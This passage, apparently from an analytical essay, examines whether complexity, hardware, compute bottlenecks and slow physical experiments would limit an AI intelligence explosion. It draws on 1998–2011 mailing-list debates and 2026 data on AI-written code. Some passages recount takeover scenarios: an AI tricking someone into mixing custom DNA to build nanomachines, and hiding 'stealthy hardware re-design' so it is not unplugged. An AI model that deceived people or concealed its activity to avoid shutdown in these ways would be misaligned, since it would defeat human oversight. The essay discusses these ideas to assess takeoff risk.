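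Hall found his best case for unlimited improvement in science. Individual scientists become set in their ways, but the scientific community keeps finding new ways to think, and Hall saw no upper bound on what it could learn. He concluded that AIs could improve themselves without limit only once there was a community of them at the level of research scientists. He also thought that even with a complete theory of the mind, engineers would need years to turn it into software, and the early versions would be full of bugs. He therefore expected a slower takeoff than people had imagined.

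Copying one good AI researcher might produce the research community sooner than Hall expected, but the copies would share its biases. In Hall's account, scientists make progress partly because their biases differ. He was clearly wrong to predict that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of AI when he made the prediction.

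### The complexity brake

The best-known name for the objection, the "complexity brake", came after the mailing-list debates. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves coined it in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) to describe a pattern they saw in science. As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need increasingly specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories become more complicated. The article was a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity by 2045. Allen and Greaves thought it might happen one day, but only after a very long time.

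AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the argument step by step. People could get the software for human-level AI by understanding the brain in detail, by duplicating it, or by building something equivalent from scratch. The brake slows both the study of the brain and attempts to build from scratch. Duplication does not avoid the problem, because even a good scan is of little use to people who don't know how the scanned parts behave. AI Impacts thought Allen's article gave too little evidence to judge whether progress would be too slow. Judging that would require comparable measures of how fast brain science and AI were advancing.

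Brown's principle applies to a machine that is already improving itself, whereas the complexity brake mostly concerns how long people will take to build that machine. Even if the complexity brake is entirely right, a takeoff could still take only days once the machine is built.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so the Singularity does not require understanding the brain. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. Kurzweil also argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly compact, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. This is a reasonable point about how much information a designer would need, but it is little guide to how hard that information is to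 find.

### What training changed

Alan Turing had considered a way round the problem in 1950. As Hall recounts, Turing estimated that sixty people programming at his pace would need fifty years to write an adult mind. He suggested writing a child's mind instead and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained little mechanism and "lots of blank sheets".

The builders of today's leading models did something similar. They wrote a fairly short program that describes a neural network and how to train it. Training, mostly on text written by people, then set the network's billions of internal numbers, called weights. At each step, the program compares the network's predictions with the actual text, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

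This is close to what Leitl had in mind in 1998. A search produces a working design that nobody has to understand. The calculation also gives the direction in which to change each weight, which makes the search far more efficient than random mutation. Allen and Greaves were wrong to think that creating such software required a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Cannon was right that it didn't, though developers created it without scanning a brain.

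The rapid improvement in algorithms since GPT-2 shows that Atkins's flat curve did not last for AI, either. Ordinary programming took longer to change. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that programmers and their tools submitted about a billion code changes to GitHub, the largest site for sharing software, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 they were submitting 275 million a week. Atkins had asked for better tools and real advances, which a count of code changes does not measure, but AI coding agents are themselves the kind of tool Atkins found missing.

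Goertzel was closer to right than Yudkowsky about how an AI would learn to program. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human-written code in the same training that taught them human language, and no one had to build a codic cortex. Goertzel was also right about the order that mattered most for takeoff speed, since models could hold a conversation and draw on much of human knowledge before they could do serious work on their own development. But Yudkowsky's point about experiments was a good one. A computer can run a program and check the result automatically, which isn't possible for most uses of language, so developers can give a model vast amounts of practice at programming.

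### Writing code and redesigning a network

Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to 金融界's Chinese financial news report *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Claude's share was in the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and engineers produced eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If both sets of figures count the same kind of code, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter.

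Anthropic's models have not improved nearly 45 times as fast. METR found that the pace only about doubled, although it used a different starting period. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, because an AI can write long programs that do little. When coding gets faster, other parts of the work also become the limit, such as the algorithm that AI can't improve in Cunningham and colleagues' example.

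Checking is one of those other tasks. The Next Web reports that by June 2026, human review of Claude's code had become the constraint at Anthropic. That is roughly what the SL4 member's remark about proving that nothing had broken would suggest. Anthropic now also has Claude review each proposed change. It calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service, leaving the rest for people or other tools to find.

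An AI can write code without understanding the system that the code produces. Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program whose intelligence lay in its source code, so if it understood the code, it would understand itself. A language model's source code mostly describes how to multiply large tables of numbers. Its abilities lie in the weights, which no programmer wrote and nobody can read as they would read a program. Claude can write better code for processing data, running experiments and training the next model, but that doesn't let it look through its own weights and correct a flaw in its reasoning.

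An AI can still improve its successor without that kind of understanding. Farmers bred better wheat by trying variants and keeping the best for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes. AI developers similarly change the data, the network's structure or the training method, then train a model and measure the result. Complexity still makes the work harder, because developers often can't predict what a change will do and have to run an experiment to find out. This puts more strain on computing and training time than on the patience of programmers, which Brown had expected to run out.

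According to The Decoder, Anthropic says that no AI has yet designed its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making this kind of self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. An AI could design its successor just by running the whole cycle of experiments and training without human help, but it would still have to wait for each new model to train. To improve itself in hours, as Yudkowsky imagined, it would probably need to understand its weights well enough to edit them directly. This ability would be a codic cortex for neural networks instead of code.

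## The need for faster hardware

The computer an AI runs on limits how much it can improve by rewriting its own program. In December 1998, in the post that began the argument about complexity, Billy Brown told the Extropians list that an AI couldn't expect to optimise its way to superintelligence on ordinary machines. He thought it might manage with a lot of luck, but would more probably improve in sharp jumps, with lulls while it waited for faster hardware.

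Brown also thought the problem was circular, because a superintelligence would probably need computers built with molecular nanotechnology, but designing that nanotechnology would take something close to a superintelligence. Leitl's idea of repeating one simple cell throughout a computer was partly an answer to this. But Brown had a more general reason for expecting lulls, writing on 15 December that any narrow field that runs ahead of the rest eventually has to wait for an advance in some unrelated technology.

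### A later start and a faster takeoff

In February 1999 Brown thought "the only real question" was whether the first AIs would have to wait for superhuman hardware. Four days later, Brown worked through three cases in *Intelligence, IE, and SI* (1999).

In the first, a human-level AI starts up around 2020 on a machine about as powerful as a brain. It works at roughly human speed, so improving itself could take years or decades, and it may run out of ideas and have to wait for a better machine. In the second, AI is harder to build and arrives a decade or two later, when the hardware is a thousand times faster. The same program finishes its first round of improvements in days. In the third, AI arrives in the 2050s on hardware a million times faster than a brain, and the first round takes a few minutes. The arithmetic is right, since ten years divided by a thousand is under four days, and divided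 by a million it is about five minutes.

The longer programmers take to build the first AI, the more hardware will be available to it when they succeed. That makes it harder to doubt both that AI would come soon and that it would take off quickly.

But Brown assumed that improving an AI consists of thinking and writing code, which a faster processor speeds up in proportion. Developers have instead used faster hardware to train larger models, and a large training run can still take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They also calculate that if AIs reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. So Brown's surplus exists, but largely in the form of many AIs working in parallel, which can't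 shorten a training run just by thinking faster.

### Chips that take weeks to make

Like Solomonoff, Yudkowsky sometimes illustrated runaway growth with AIs that speed up the computers they run on. In September 1998 he told the list that this "Recursive Moore's Law" was only an introduction to the idea of explosive growth. He said that nothing justified assuming the eighteen-month doubling time would continue forever, and that the scenario ignored nanotechnology and gains in intelligence.

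Doug Jones, who worked for the Rotary Rocket Company, accepted that an AI could improve its own software, but argued that the AI would still need faster chips to think faster (Jones 1999, *Re: Singularity in 18 months?/ hardware fab latency*). Even if the AI were a brilliant chip designer, the programs that turn a design into a layout would run no faster for it than for people with good tools, and a prototype takes several weeks to pass through the factory. Jones concluded that the doubling time in a takeoff would probably be no shorter than a month. Much faster doubling would require a new kind of factory, which people would have to help build.

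Ten doublings multiply computing power by 1,024. They take ten months at one doubling a month, and fifteen years at one every eighteen months, the usual figure for Moore's Law. Jones thought the monthly pace made the Singularity "a bit less daunting" and gave people more time to prepare. That pace does rule out a takeoff in days that depends on new chips. But a thousandfold gain in ten months is still extremely fast, and few governments could pass a law in that time.

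A month was also the shortest time Jones thought possible, and it now looks too short. A prototype proves that a chip design works, but an AI that runs on many thousands of chips gains little until a factory has made enough new ones to replace them. Chan and colleagues say hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

Yudkowsky replied the same day, proposing a method that did not involve chips. He argued that an AI could email a DNA sequence to a company that makes DNA to order, have the DNA sent to a protein synthesiser, and get its custom molecules in about a week, or sooner if it paid for overnight delivery. That evening Jones (1999), in *Hardware fab latency/protein processors*, answered that nobody was even remotely close to making a microprocessor out of DNA or protein. Jones allowed that engineers could perhaps evolve a better design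 from a marginal one, but they would then have to study the result to find out what it was, and it would probably do well on the test they had bred it for and worse on everything else. Jones wrote that "my point stands" until somebody could make new hardware quickly.

The objection held up for a long time. The leading AI systems of 2026 still run on silicon chips from conventional factories. Nanotechnology would remove the wait for faster hardware if it worked as its advocates hoped, but an AI would first have to develop it, which would take physical experiments.

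### Leitl's two bottlenecks

Jones assumed that faster chips would make an AI more capable. In October 2000 the writer Damien Broderick suggested on the Extropians list that AI might depend on raising computing power by brute force. Leitl answered that there were two bottlenecks, getting hardware with enough speed and memory and finding a way to program it to act intelligently. He thought the two were connected, because a machine's design determines which kinds of program run well on it.

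Leitl proposed to deal with them in two stages. Researchers would first use existing computers to search for a general way of making machines intelligent, narrowing the search with neuroscience and simulations of artificial life. The machines would then improve themselves by looking for the best combination of hardware and program. Leitl thought positive feedback could easily start at that point, and wanted people to proceed "very, very carefully".

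Leitl favoured hardware made of huge arrays of simple cells, connected mostly to their neighbours. He estimated that custom circuits could fit almost a billion cells on a 300-millimetre silicon wafer, and that molecular circuits could fit about a trillion into a sugar cube. He thought a cabinet of a thousand ordinary signal processors would be enough to start with. Leitl wrote that Yudkowsky was "below my radar screen" as long as he wasn't assembling machines of that class and well beyond it.

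Leitl was right to treat the two problems as one. Neural networks were decades old when researchers began to train them on graphics chips, which perform thousands of simple calculations at once, and chip companies have since designed hardware for them. The amount of hardware needed therefore depends on the program, and Yudkowsky's main reply to the hardware objection relied on the same fact.

### More from the same machine

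An AI can free computing power on its existing machine by improving its code, and Yudkowsky had argued in 1998 that a wasteful first seed AI could free a great deal. He thought a superintelligence might be able to write a self-improving program for a Mac Plus, a small home computer of the 1980s, though he doubted that any human or seed AI could. An AI could also spread to other computers on the internet, but that supply is limited too. Yudkowsky conceded that hardware might affect an AI's course as much as all the details of its design, and that the AI could therefore stall at almost any level, depending on how much computing power it had.

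The savings have been large. The computing needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which equals more than nine doublings of hardware and is close to the thousandfold gain in Jones's example. But developers took seven years to achieve this, while their stock of computers was growing fast. Some of the savings also seem to appear only on large machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold at the scale of the leading ones. If so, a company that stopped adding computers would probably lose some of its software progress too.

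Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that such savings could sustain the loop on a fixed stock of machines only if AI also became more capable. An AI becomes more capable when it can do more of the tasks that AI research involves, and more efficient when it gets more work on those tasks out of the same computers. Greater capability alone soon stops helping, because it spreads the same computers over more tasks without adding any researchers. Greater efficiency alone fails because the tasks still left to humans hold up the research. The slower of the two kinds of progress sets the pace of the explosion.

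In Tadepalli's central estimates, capability is the easier condition to meet. Each doubling of cumulative research cuts the share of tasks that only humans can do to about 40% of its previous size, which is easily fast enough. The same doubling makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs slightly more than 2. Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and 49% of the runs ended in an explosion. That figure mainly shows how close the estimates are to the threshold and, as Tadepalli points out, isn't the probability of an explosion. None of the runs in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains exploded, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

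The figure of 2.1 may be too high, because it measures research effort by staff alone, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. If computing makes up two thirds of the effort, as in the earlier estimate of returns, and grew 3.3-fold a year, the efficiency gain for each doubling of effort falls to about 1.8, and the loop slows down. Tadepalli's model also counts only the computers that run AI researchers, not the ones that test their ideas, although most of the recent argument about hardware concerns those tests.

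### Experiments need computers too

AI developers rely on experiments that use a great deal of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly shape a released product. Estimates are similar for several Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of openly published models.

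If AIs replaced the human researchers, proposing changes would take little effort, but testing them would still take a lot of computing time. A million AI researchers might think of a million changes in a day, but if the company's computers could test only a thousand, the rest would have to wait. The AIs could choose the most promising thousand and end tests early when they were going badly. But even after they had learned as much as they could from each test, each further improvement would take more tests to find, because they would already have found the easy ones. Progress would then slow down if the number of computers stayed fixed.

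Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models, argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) that the leading companies were unlikely to let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of computing power, because it was so scarce. Most of it went towards fairly predictable gains for the next model. He expected people and AI to do research together for at least the next few years.

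Companies have handed over more of the work than this suggests. Chan and colleagues report that, with only broad human supervision, AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development in March 2026 and 26% by August. But these figures measure the amount of work, and an AI can do a lot of work without deciding which large experiments to run.

Even forecasters who expect a fast takeoff allow for constraints that slow it considerably. A reader who defended *AI 2027* against Lambert explained that, in its scenario, a company uses a fifth of its computers to run 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking 40 times as fast as a person. The copies are equivalent to about 8 million workers, but in the scenario they speed up research only about 25-fold.

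### Can researchers replace computing power?

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per worker, the elasticity is 2. When it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of computers. When it is below 1 and the stock of computers is fixed, adding researchers can speed up progress only to a certain point, no matter how many are added.

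In the standard model, if computing and labour each account for half of research effort today and the elasticity is σ, that ceiling is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the present speed. If computing accounts for two thirds, the ceiling is 1.5^(σ/(1 − σ)) times the present speed.

| Elasticity | Highest speed if computing is half of research effort | Highest speed if computing is two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's | 1.5 times today's |
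| 0.67 | 4 times | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times | 7.6 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times | 58 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, pointed out that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, then without more computers, even unlimited superintelligent researchers could raise the pace of progress to at most about six times its current speed.

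In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson explained why he found this unconvincing. Economists typically measure the elasticity where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply that ratio by thousands or more. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, their median guess was six times. Over longer periods, industries also find new methods that make better use of whatever is plentiful, and AIs that think fast might do so within weeks.

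Davidson thought a ceiling below ten times today's speed was implausible and put the elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing power would hardly matter at first but could stop an explosion later. He estimated a 10–40% chance that software improvements alone would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

His objections to the manufacturing figure are good, but his replacement is mostly the judgement of people in the field. It also depends on his assumption that computing is half of research effort. If the share is two thirds, the low end of his range gives a ceiling of 7.6, which he would call implausible. The ceiling perhaps matters less for the lists' question than for ours. At 32 times the present speed, a year's progress takes eleven days, which is alarming but wouldn't take an AI from human to vastly superhuman ability in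 an afternoon.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering staff, wages, computing and the rental price of chips. They calculated how much more computing the companies used per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

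The first version of their model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means researchers could readily replace computing. The second version counted experiments close in size to the company's largest model, instead of raw computing power, and gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

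The same history produced both answers because computing became much cheaper, but the largest models grew even faster. Compared with a researcher's wages, the cost of a unit of computing fell while the cost of a full-size experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. If they were buying units of computing, they seem to have readily substituted it for researchers' work as its price fell, but if they were buying full-size experiments, they seem to have spent more because they needed those experiments.

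Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the number of full-size experiments never changed, which could make the second result badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing that year went into experiments, though the two sources may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

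### Small experiments and large models

The two results matter more because no one knows how large an experiment has to be. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of computing for experiments, and its largest model takes 100 units to train. It can test ten ideas at full size, or 10,000 ideas on small models that take 0.1 units each. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many tests on models of that ability. But if it uses the algorithm to build a more capable model with the same 100 units, it can still test only ten ideas at full size.

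Small tests help only if their results hold for large models. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to predict large models' results from small ones doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion is possible, because it multiplies the number of useful tests by the same amount at every stage. To affect that, AIs would have to keep getting better at these predictions as the models grew.

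Davidson's best evidence that algorithmic progress might not require full-size experiments is that it didn't slow over the previous ten years, even though the number of these experiments the world could run fell significantly. The number fell because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing. This evidence works against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it is weaker against a milder one, because the total computing available for experiments of all sizes was growing rapidly over the same years, and no company has tried to maintain its progress without that growth.

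Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call the evidence on computing mixed. They accept that an explosion through software alone looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, but they don't know whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but other changes may work in small models and fail in large ones. An AI company could test this directly by giving similar teams different amounts of computing and comparing what they discover.

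### How fast the chips arrive

In practice, the stock of computers keeps growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported on 29 October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. This is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

These figures support Jones's argument that factories limit how fast hardware improves. Ten doublings at nine months each take seven and a half years, compared with the ten months Jones allowed. Growth in chip sales has slowed even though AI companies, by an estimate that Chan and colleagues cite, are now investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Much of that growth comes from making more chips, which Jones left out. The total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs,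 doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, so the average chip was only about a fifth more powerful.

The growth in sales is also evidence against Brown's argument about long lulls. An AI company doesn't have to wait for the next big advance in hardware, because each quarter usually brings more new computing power than the last.

A growing supply of chips speeds up research but doesn't necessarily make it explosive. *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms*, a discussion on LessWrong, explains that if software and computing power both grow exponentially, their product is still only exponential. Hardware would produce an explosion only if its own growth kept accelerating, with better AI leading to better chips in ever shorter cycles. The slowdown since 2023 shows no sign of that so far.

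AI can also earn the money to buy hardware instead of inventing it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys more computers, which help to produce better models. They consider it self-evident that this already happens inside AI companies. The loop could continue even if researchers can't substitute for computing power at all, but it would run no faster than people can build chip factories, data centres and power stations.

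## The need for slow physical experiments

A faster computer lets an AI think faster, but it doesn't speed up a chemical reaction, a growing crystal or a dividing cell. If the AI needs a fact that nobody has measured, it has to set up an experiment and wait for the result. Sceptics argued that this wait would keep even a very intelligent machine from progressing much faster than physical processes allow.

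Waiting for physical experiments could slow an AI's self-improvement, or only what the AI does outside its computers. An AI might become vastly superhuman within a week and still need years to build anything new. People on the lists often didn't distinguish the two, because they expected nanotechnology both to supply the AI's hardware and to transform the world.

### Self-replicating machines within days

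Leitl did not expect a long wait. In July 1998 he told the Extropians list about trends in laboratory equipment, such as DNA sequencers, very large databases of chemical reactions and the automatic screening of new compounds. He thought that before many years had passed, a device not much larger than a desktop would be enough to start a self-replicating molecular machine. Only the know-how was missing, and he guessed that the job needed about as much as a team of pretty good human experts would have. He thought a fledgling superintelligence could do it in a few days, after which it would have nearly ideal hardware and could grow exponentially.

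Sequencing and automated chemistry have advanced greatly since then, but no team of experts has built a self-copying machine of this kind. Much of the know-how may come only from failed attempts in the laboratory, though Leitl treated it as something a clever enough mind could work out.

Robert Bradbury, a regular on the list who wrote about computers as large as solar systems, was less confident. In a message that Leitl answered on 26 January 2002, he argued that a superintelligence would reach a limit and need humans to supply better hardware, unless it could turn designs into matter as easily as a computer runs a program. He cited opinions that clever algorithms alone might bring only a ten- to hundredfold gain. The 700-fold saving since GPT-2 exceeds that, although developers had a growing stock of computers to help them.

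Leitl replied that he saw no significant barrier to growth, and that experiments could themselves become faster. He said a few robots at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays, might work out the structure of a small protein within hours. Bradbury cited the company Cellzome, which had used robots to analyse a third of yeast's proteins by early 2002, but he thought such automation brought one jump, followed by steady progress.

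### Bradbury and the laws of physics

That May, list members discussed how quickly an AI would turn planets into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Bradbury (2002), in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, wrote that any AI, however smart, would still be bound by the laws of physics and would need time and energy to lift material out of the planets' gravity and move it around the solar system. He expected humanity to have at least a thousand years to adapt, so he doubted there would be a hard takeoff, "at least in the physical realm".

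Leitl agreed the next day that growth had physical limits, but pointed out that an exponential process uses up material quickly. He argued that an AI could begin with small rocks already in space and would not need many years to dim the Sun.

The arithmetic mostly favours Leitl. A one-kilogram machine has to double about 78 times to reach the mass of Mercury. At one doubling a month, that takes six and a half years, while Bradbury's thousand years would mean one doubling every 13 years. But having more machines doesn't shorten travel time. Bradbury put Neptune's moon Triton near the top of the list of raw materials, and Voyager 2 took twelve years to reach Neptune.

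They also disagreed about how long an AI would need to design its new hardware. Bradbury cited Drexler's figure of 10^148 possible patterns of atoms in a cubic nanometre, and said that even the most advanced AI could not explore a fraction of them in a few days. Leitl answered that a design didn't have to be optimal to be very useful, and that physical constraints almost dictated the solution. Biology supports him. A chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^130 possible sequences, and evolution found useful ones after trying a tiny fraction of them.

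Leitl added that people could build computronium with current technology after about a decade of research and development. An AI could fit that decade into a few days only if very little of it was spent waiting for experiments.

Bradbury also objected that a superintelligence concentrated in one place would use so much power and give off so much heat that people would notice it in time to unplug it. Lee Corbin (2002) replied that an office building could already hold a great deal of computing power, with a few floors set aside for "stealthy hardware re-design". Corbin assumed that a few floors of equipment would be enough to redesign hardware quickly, which was what Bradbury doubted.

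Yudkowsky was at least as confident as Leitl. In August 1999, he saw no reason to think any difficulty would stop an AI on the internet from using "rapid infrastructure" to rebuild the planet. He was more cautious about nanotechnology developed without AI. In July 2000, he suggested that engineers might have to assemble anything more complicated than raw diamond painstakingly, watching for errors. He also suggested that materials might start at thousands or millions of dollars a gram and become ten times cheaper every year or so. At that rate, the price would take about nine years to fall from a million dollars a gram to a dollar a kilogram. An AI would presumably meet the same assembly errors at first, even if it learned from them faster.

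In an October 2004 message to SL4 about faster-than-light travel, Michael Wilson briefly listed experiments "of near-arbitrary size and complexity" among the advantages of a superintelligence with enough resources. Experiments on that scale could still take a long time.

### Sandberg's list and the reply from Loosemore and Goertzel

In early 2011 Anders Sandberg, a futurist at Oxford, asked the Extropy list, the successor to the Extropians list, what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. His candidates were economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information through experiments, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and the speed of light. He had already raised the need for experiments in *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg 2010), an account of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute. He wrote that 10,000 people researching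 for one year probably can't beat 1,000 people researching for ten, partly because researchers can't move ahead until they have the results of their experiments.

Two veterans of SL4, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, replied in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011), which defined the explosion as a rise from human-level intelligence to 100 or 1,000 times that level. They accepted that an AI would have to experiment, especially to develop faster hardware, and that some experiments might be impossible to speed up, however intelligent the AI was. But they doubted that anyone could tell in advance which ones. An AI that seemed to have to wait for a silicon crystal to grow might devise a tiny experiment that gave the same information sooner. Nanoscale equipment might also make many slow processes radically faster.

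Their main argument was that companies complain that good researchers are scarce and expensive, not that physical processes are too slow. They thought it would be too much of a coincidence for research to reach the maximum speed of experiments just when it was also limited by the supply of scientists. With twice as many scientists, they argued, some would surely find quicker ways to experiment. They concluded that the limits on experimental speed lay "further up the road, out of sight".

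The coincidence is less strange than they thought, because a project can be both short of scientists and slowed by experiments. Drug companies employ thousands of researchers and also wait years for clinical trial results. Suppose the scientists on a 100-day project spend 90 days thinking and 10 waiting for results. Thinking is the main limit, and better scientists are worth their salaries. An AI that thought a thousand times as fast would finish the thinking in about two hours, but the project would still take about ten days.

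| Share of the original time spent waiting for experiments | Speed-up if thinking becomes 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
| 0.1% | 500 times |

Near the end of the article, Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that an AI at 1,000 times the human level might well bring the next thousand years of science in a single year. In brackets, they added the assumption Sandberg had asked about, that physical experiments would not become a significant factor within that range.

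In a LessWrong discussion of the article, one reader questioned its confident claim that extra thinking time would greatly speed up discovery. The reader called faster processors the article's strongest argument, but pointed out that an AI would have to invent those processors with the intelligence it already had, as people do.

### Fewer and faster experiments

The table is based on an AI running the same experiments as people, at the same speed. An AI could do better, most obviously by running many experiments at once. This works well when the experiments don't depend on one another, as when a laboratory tests a thousand compounds against the same bacterium, but badly when each experiment builds on the last. Suppose a machine has ten stages, each with ten possible designs, and each stage takes a week to test. An AI with ten test rigs can try every design for a stage at once and finish in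 ten weeks. To finish in one week, it would have to build and test all ten billion combinations at once.

An AI could also choose its experiments better. Suppose there are a million possible explanations for some result. Finding the right one takes about 131 tests if each rules out a tenth of the remaining explanations, but only 20 if each rules out half. A yes-or-no test can't be guaranteed to rule out more than half, but an instrument that records an image or a spectrum may rule out far more. *Wouldn't a superintelligence be slowed down by the need to do physical experiments?*, an answer written for newcomers to AI safety, argues that theory can also partly replace experiment, since people often use far less of the information in their data than they could.

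Loosemore and Goertzel imagined an AI that went from school physics to inventing relativity in a day. Einstein did develop special relativity without new experiments, but he needed decades of earlier measurements of light and electricity. Astronomers then had to wait until the eclipse of 1919 to test what his later theory of gravity predicted about the bending of starlight.

Simulation is the most popular answer to the objection. The newsletter Understanding AI has argued that simulation doesn't remove the need for data, because people have to gather measurements before they can build a realistic one. A reader replied that a superintelligence would still build more accurate and efficient simulations than human engineers. Both can be right, because better simulation replaces the most experiments in fields where people have already measured a great deal.

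### Whether an AI needs a laboratory to improve itself

Loosemore and Goertzel thought faster hardware was probably the quickest route to greater intelligence. They answered the objection about software complexity by saying that the AI could always leave its software alone and develop faster hardware instead. But new hardware requires physical experiments, so they made the AI's improvement depend on laboratory work more than they had to, and their reply is open to the objection that such experiments are slow.

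Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology, or builds more chips. Only the last two have to wait for factories and physical tests. Software experiments need computers, which can be scarce, but they don't need lab work. Slow physical experiments are therefore no reason to rule out a fast takeoff in software.

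The need for physical experiments does limit what kind of superintelligence fast self-improvement would produce. An AI can check its work in mathematics and programming inside a computer, so it can practise them there indefinitely. It can't discover how an unstudied enzyme behaves in a cell that way. After a week of improving itself, an AI might be far better at mathematics than any human but know only the biological facts that people had already recorded, though it would probably draw many more conclusions from them.

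### Protein structures

List members' favourite example of thought replacing experiment was protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what it can do. Laboratories can measure this shape, but doing so often takes months for a single protein. Yudkowsky's 1999 idea of ordering custom molecules by post depended on predicting shapes rather than measuring them.

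By 2008 Yudkowsky had worked the idea out in more detail. The AI would solve the protein folding problem, order the molecules, and pay or trick somebody into mixing the vials. The mixture would form a primitive molecular machine that could take instructions, perhaps as sound from a loudspeaker, and build better machines. He imagined that this could take about a week.

In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. AlphaFold 2 was far short of a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky had been right that the problem would be solved, and had even overestimated how much intelligence it would take.

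But AlphaFold 2 made future experiments less necessary by learning from past ones, which had produced the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had added to a public database since 1971. If each took one person three months, they represent more than 40,000 years of work. The program also left the rest of Yudkowsky's plan undone. Predicting the shape of a given chain is easier than inventing one that does a new job alongside other molecules, and protein designers who use AI still make and test their candidates.

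Biologists also found an important clue to the purpose of CRISPR in stored data. Bacteria use CRISPR against viruses, and biologists now use it to edit genes. In 2005 several groups reported that short stretches of DNA in the CRISPR regions of bacteria matched viral DNA, and suggested that these stretches helped protect the bacteria. To confirm this, biologists had to expose living bacteria to viruses, and they published the result in 2007. An AI might have noticed the matches sooner, but it would still have had to wait for the bacteria to grow.

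### Nanomachines without trials

AlphaFold also became evidence in a later argument about nanotechnology. A 2023 LessWrong post, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, accepted that an AI might eventually build self-replicating nanomachines, but denied that it could design ones on a computer that would work the first time. Engineers can design a complicated circuit board that works the first time because its components have already been studied, but nobody has a comparable set of well-understood parts for nanomachines. The AI would need good laboratories to test parts, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed. People who controlled those laboratories could therefore delay this work by years.

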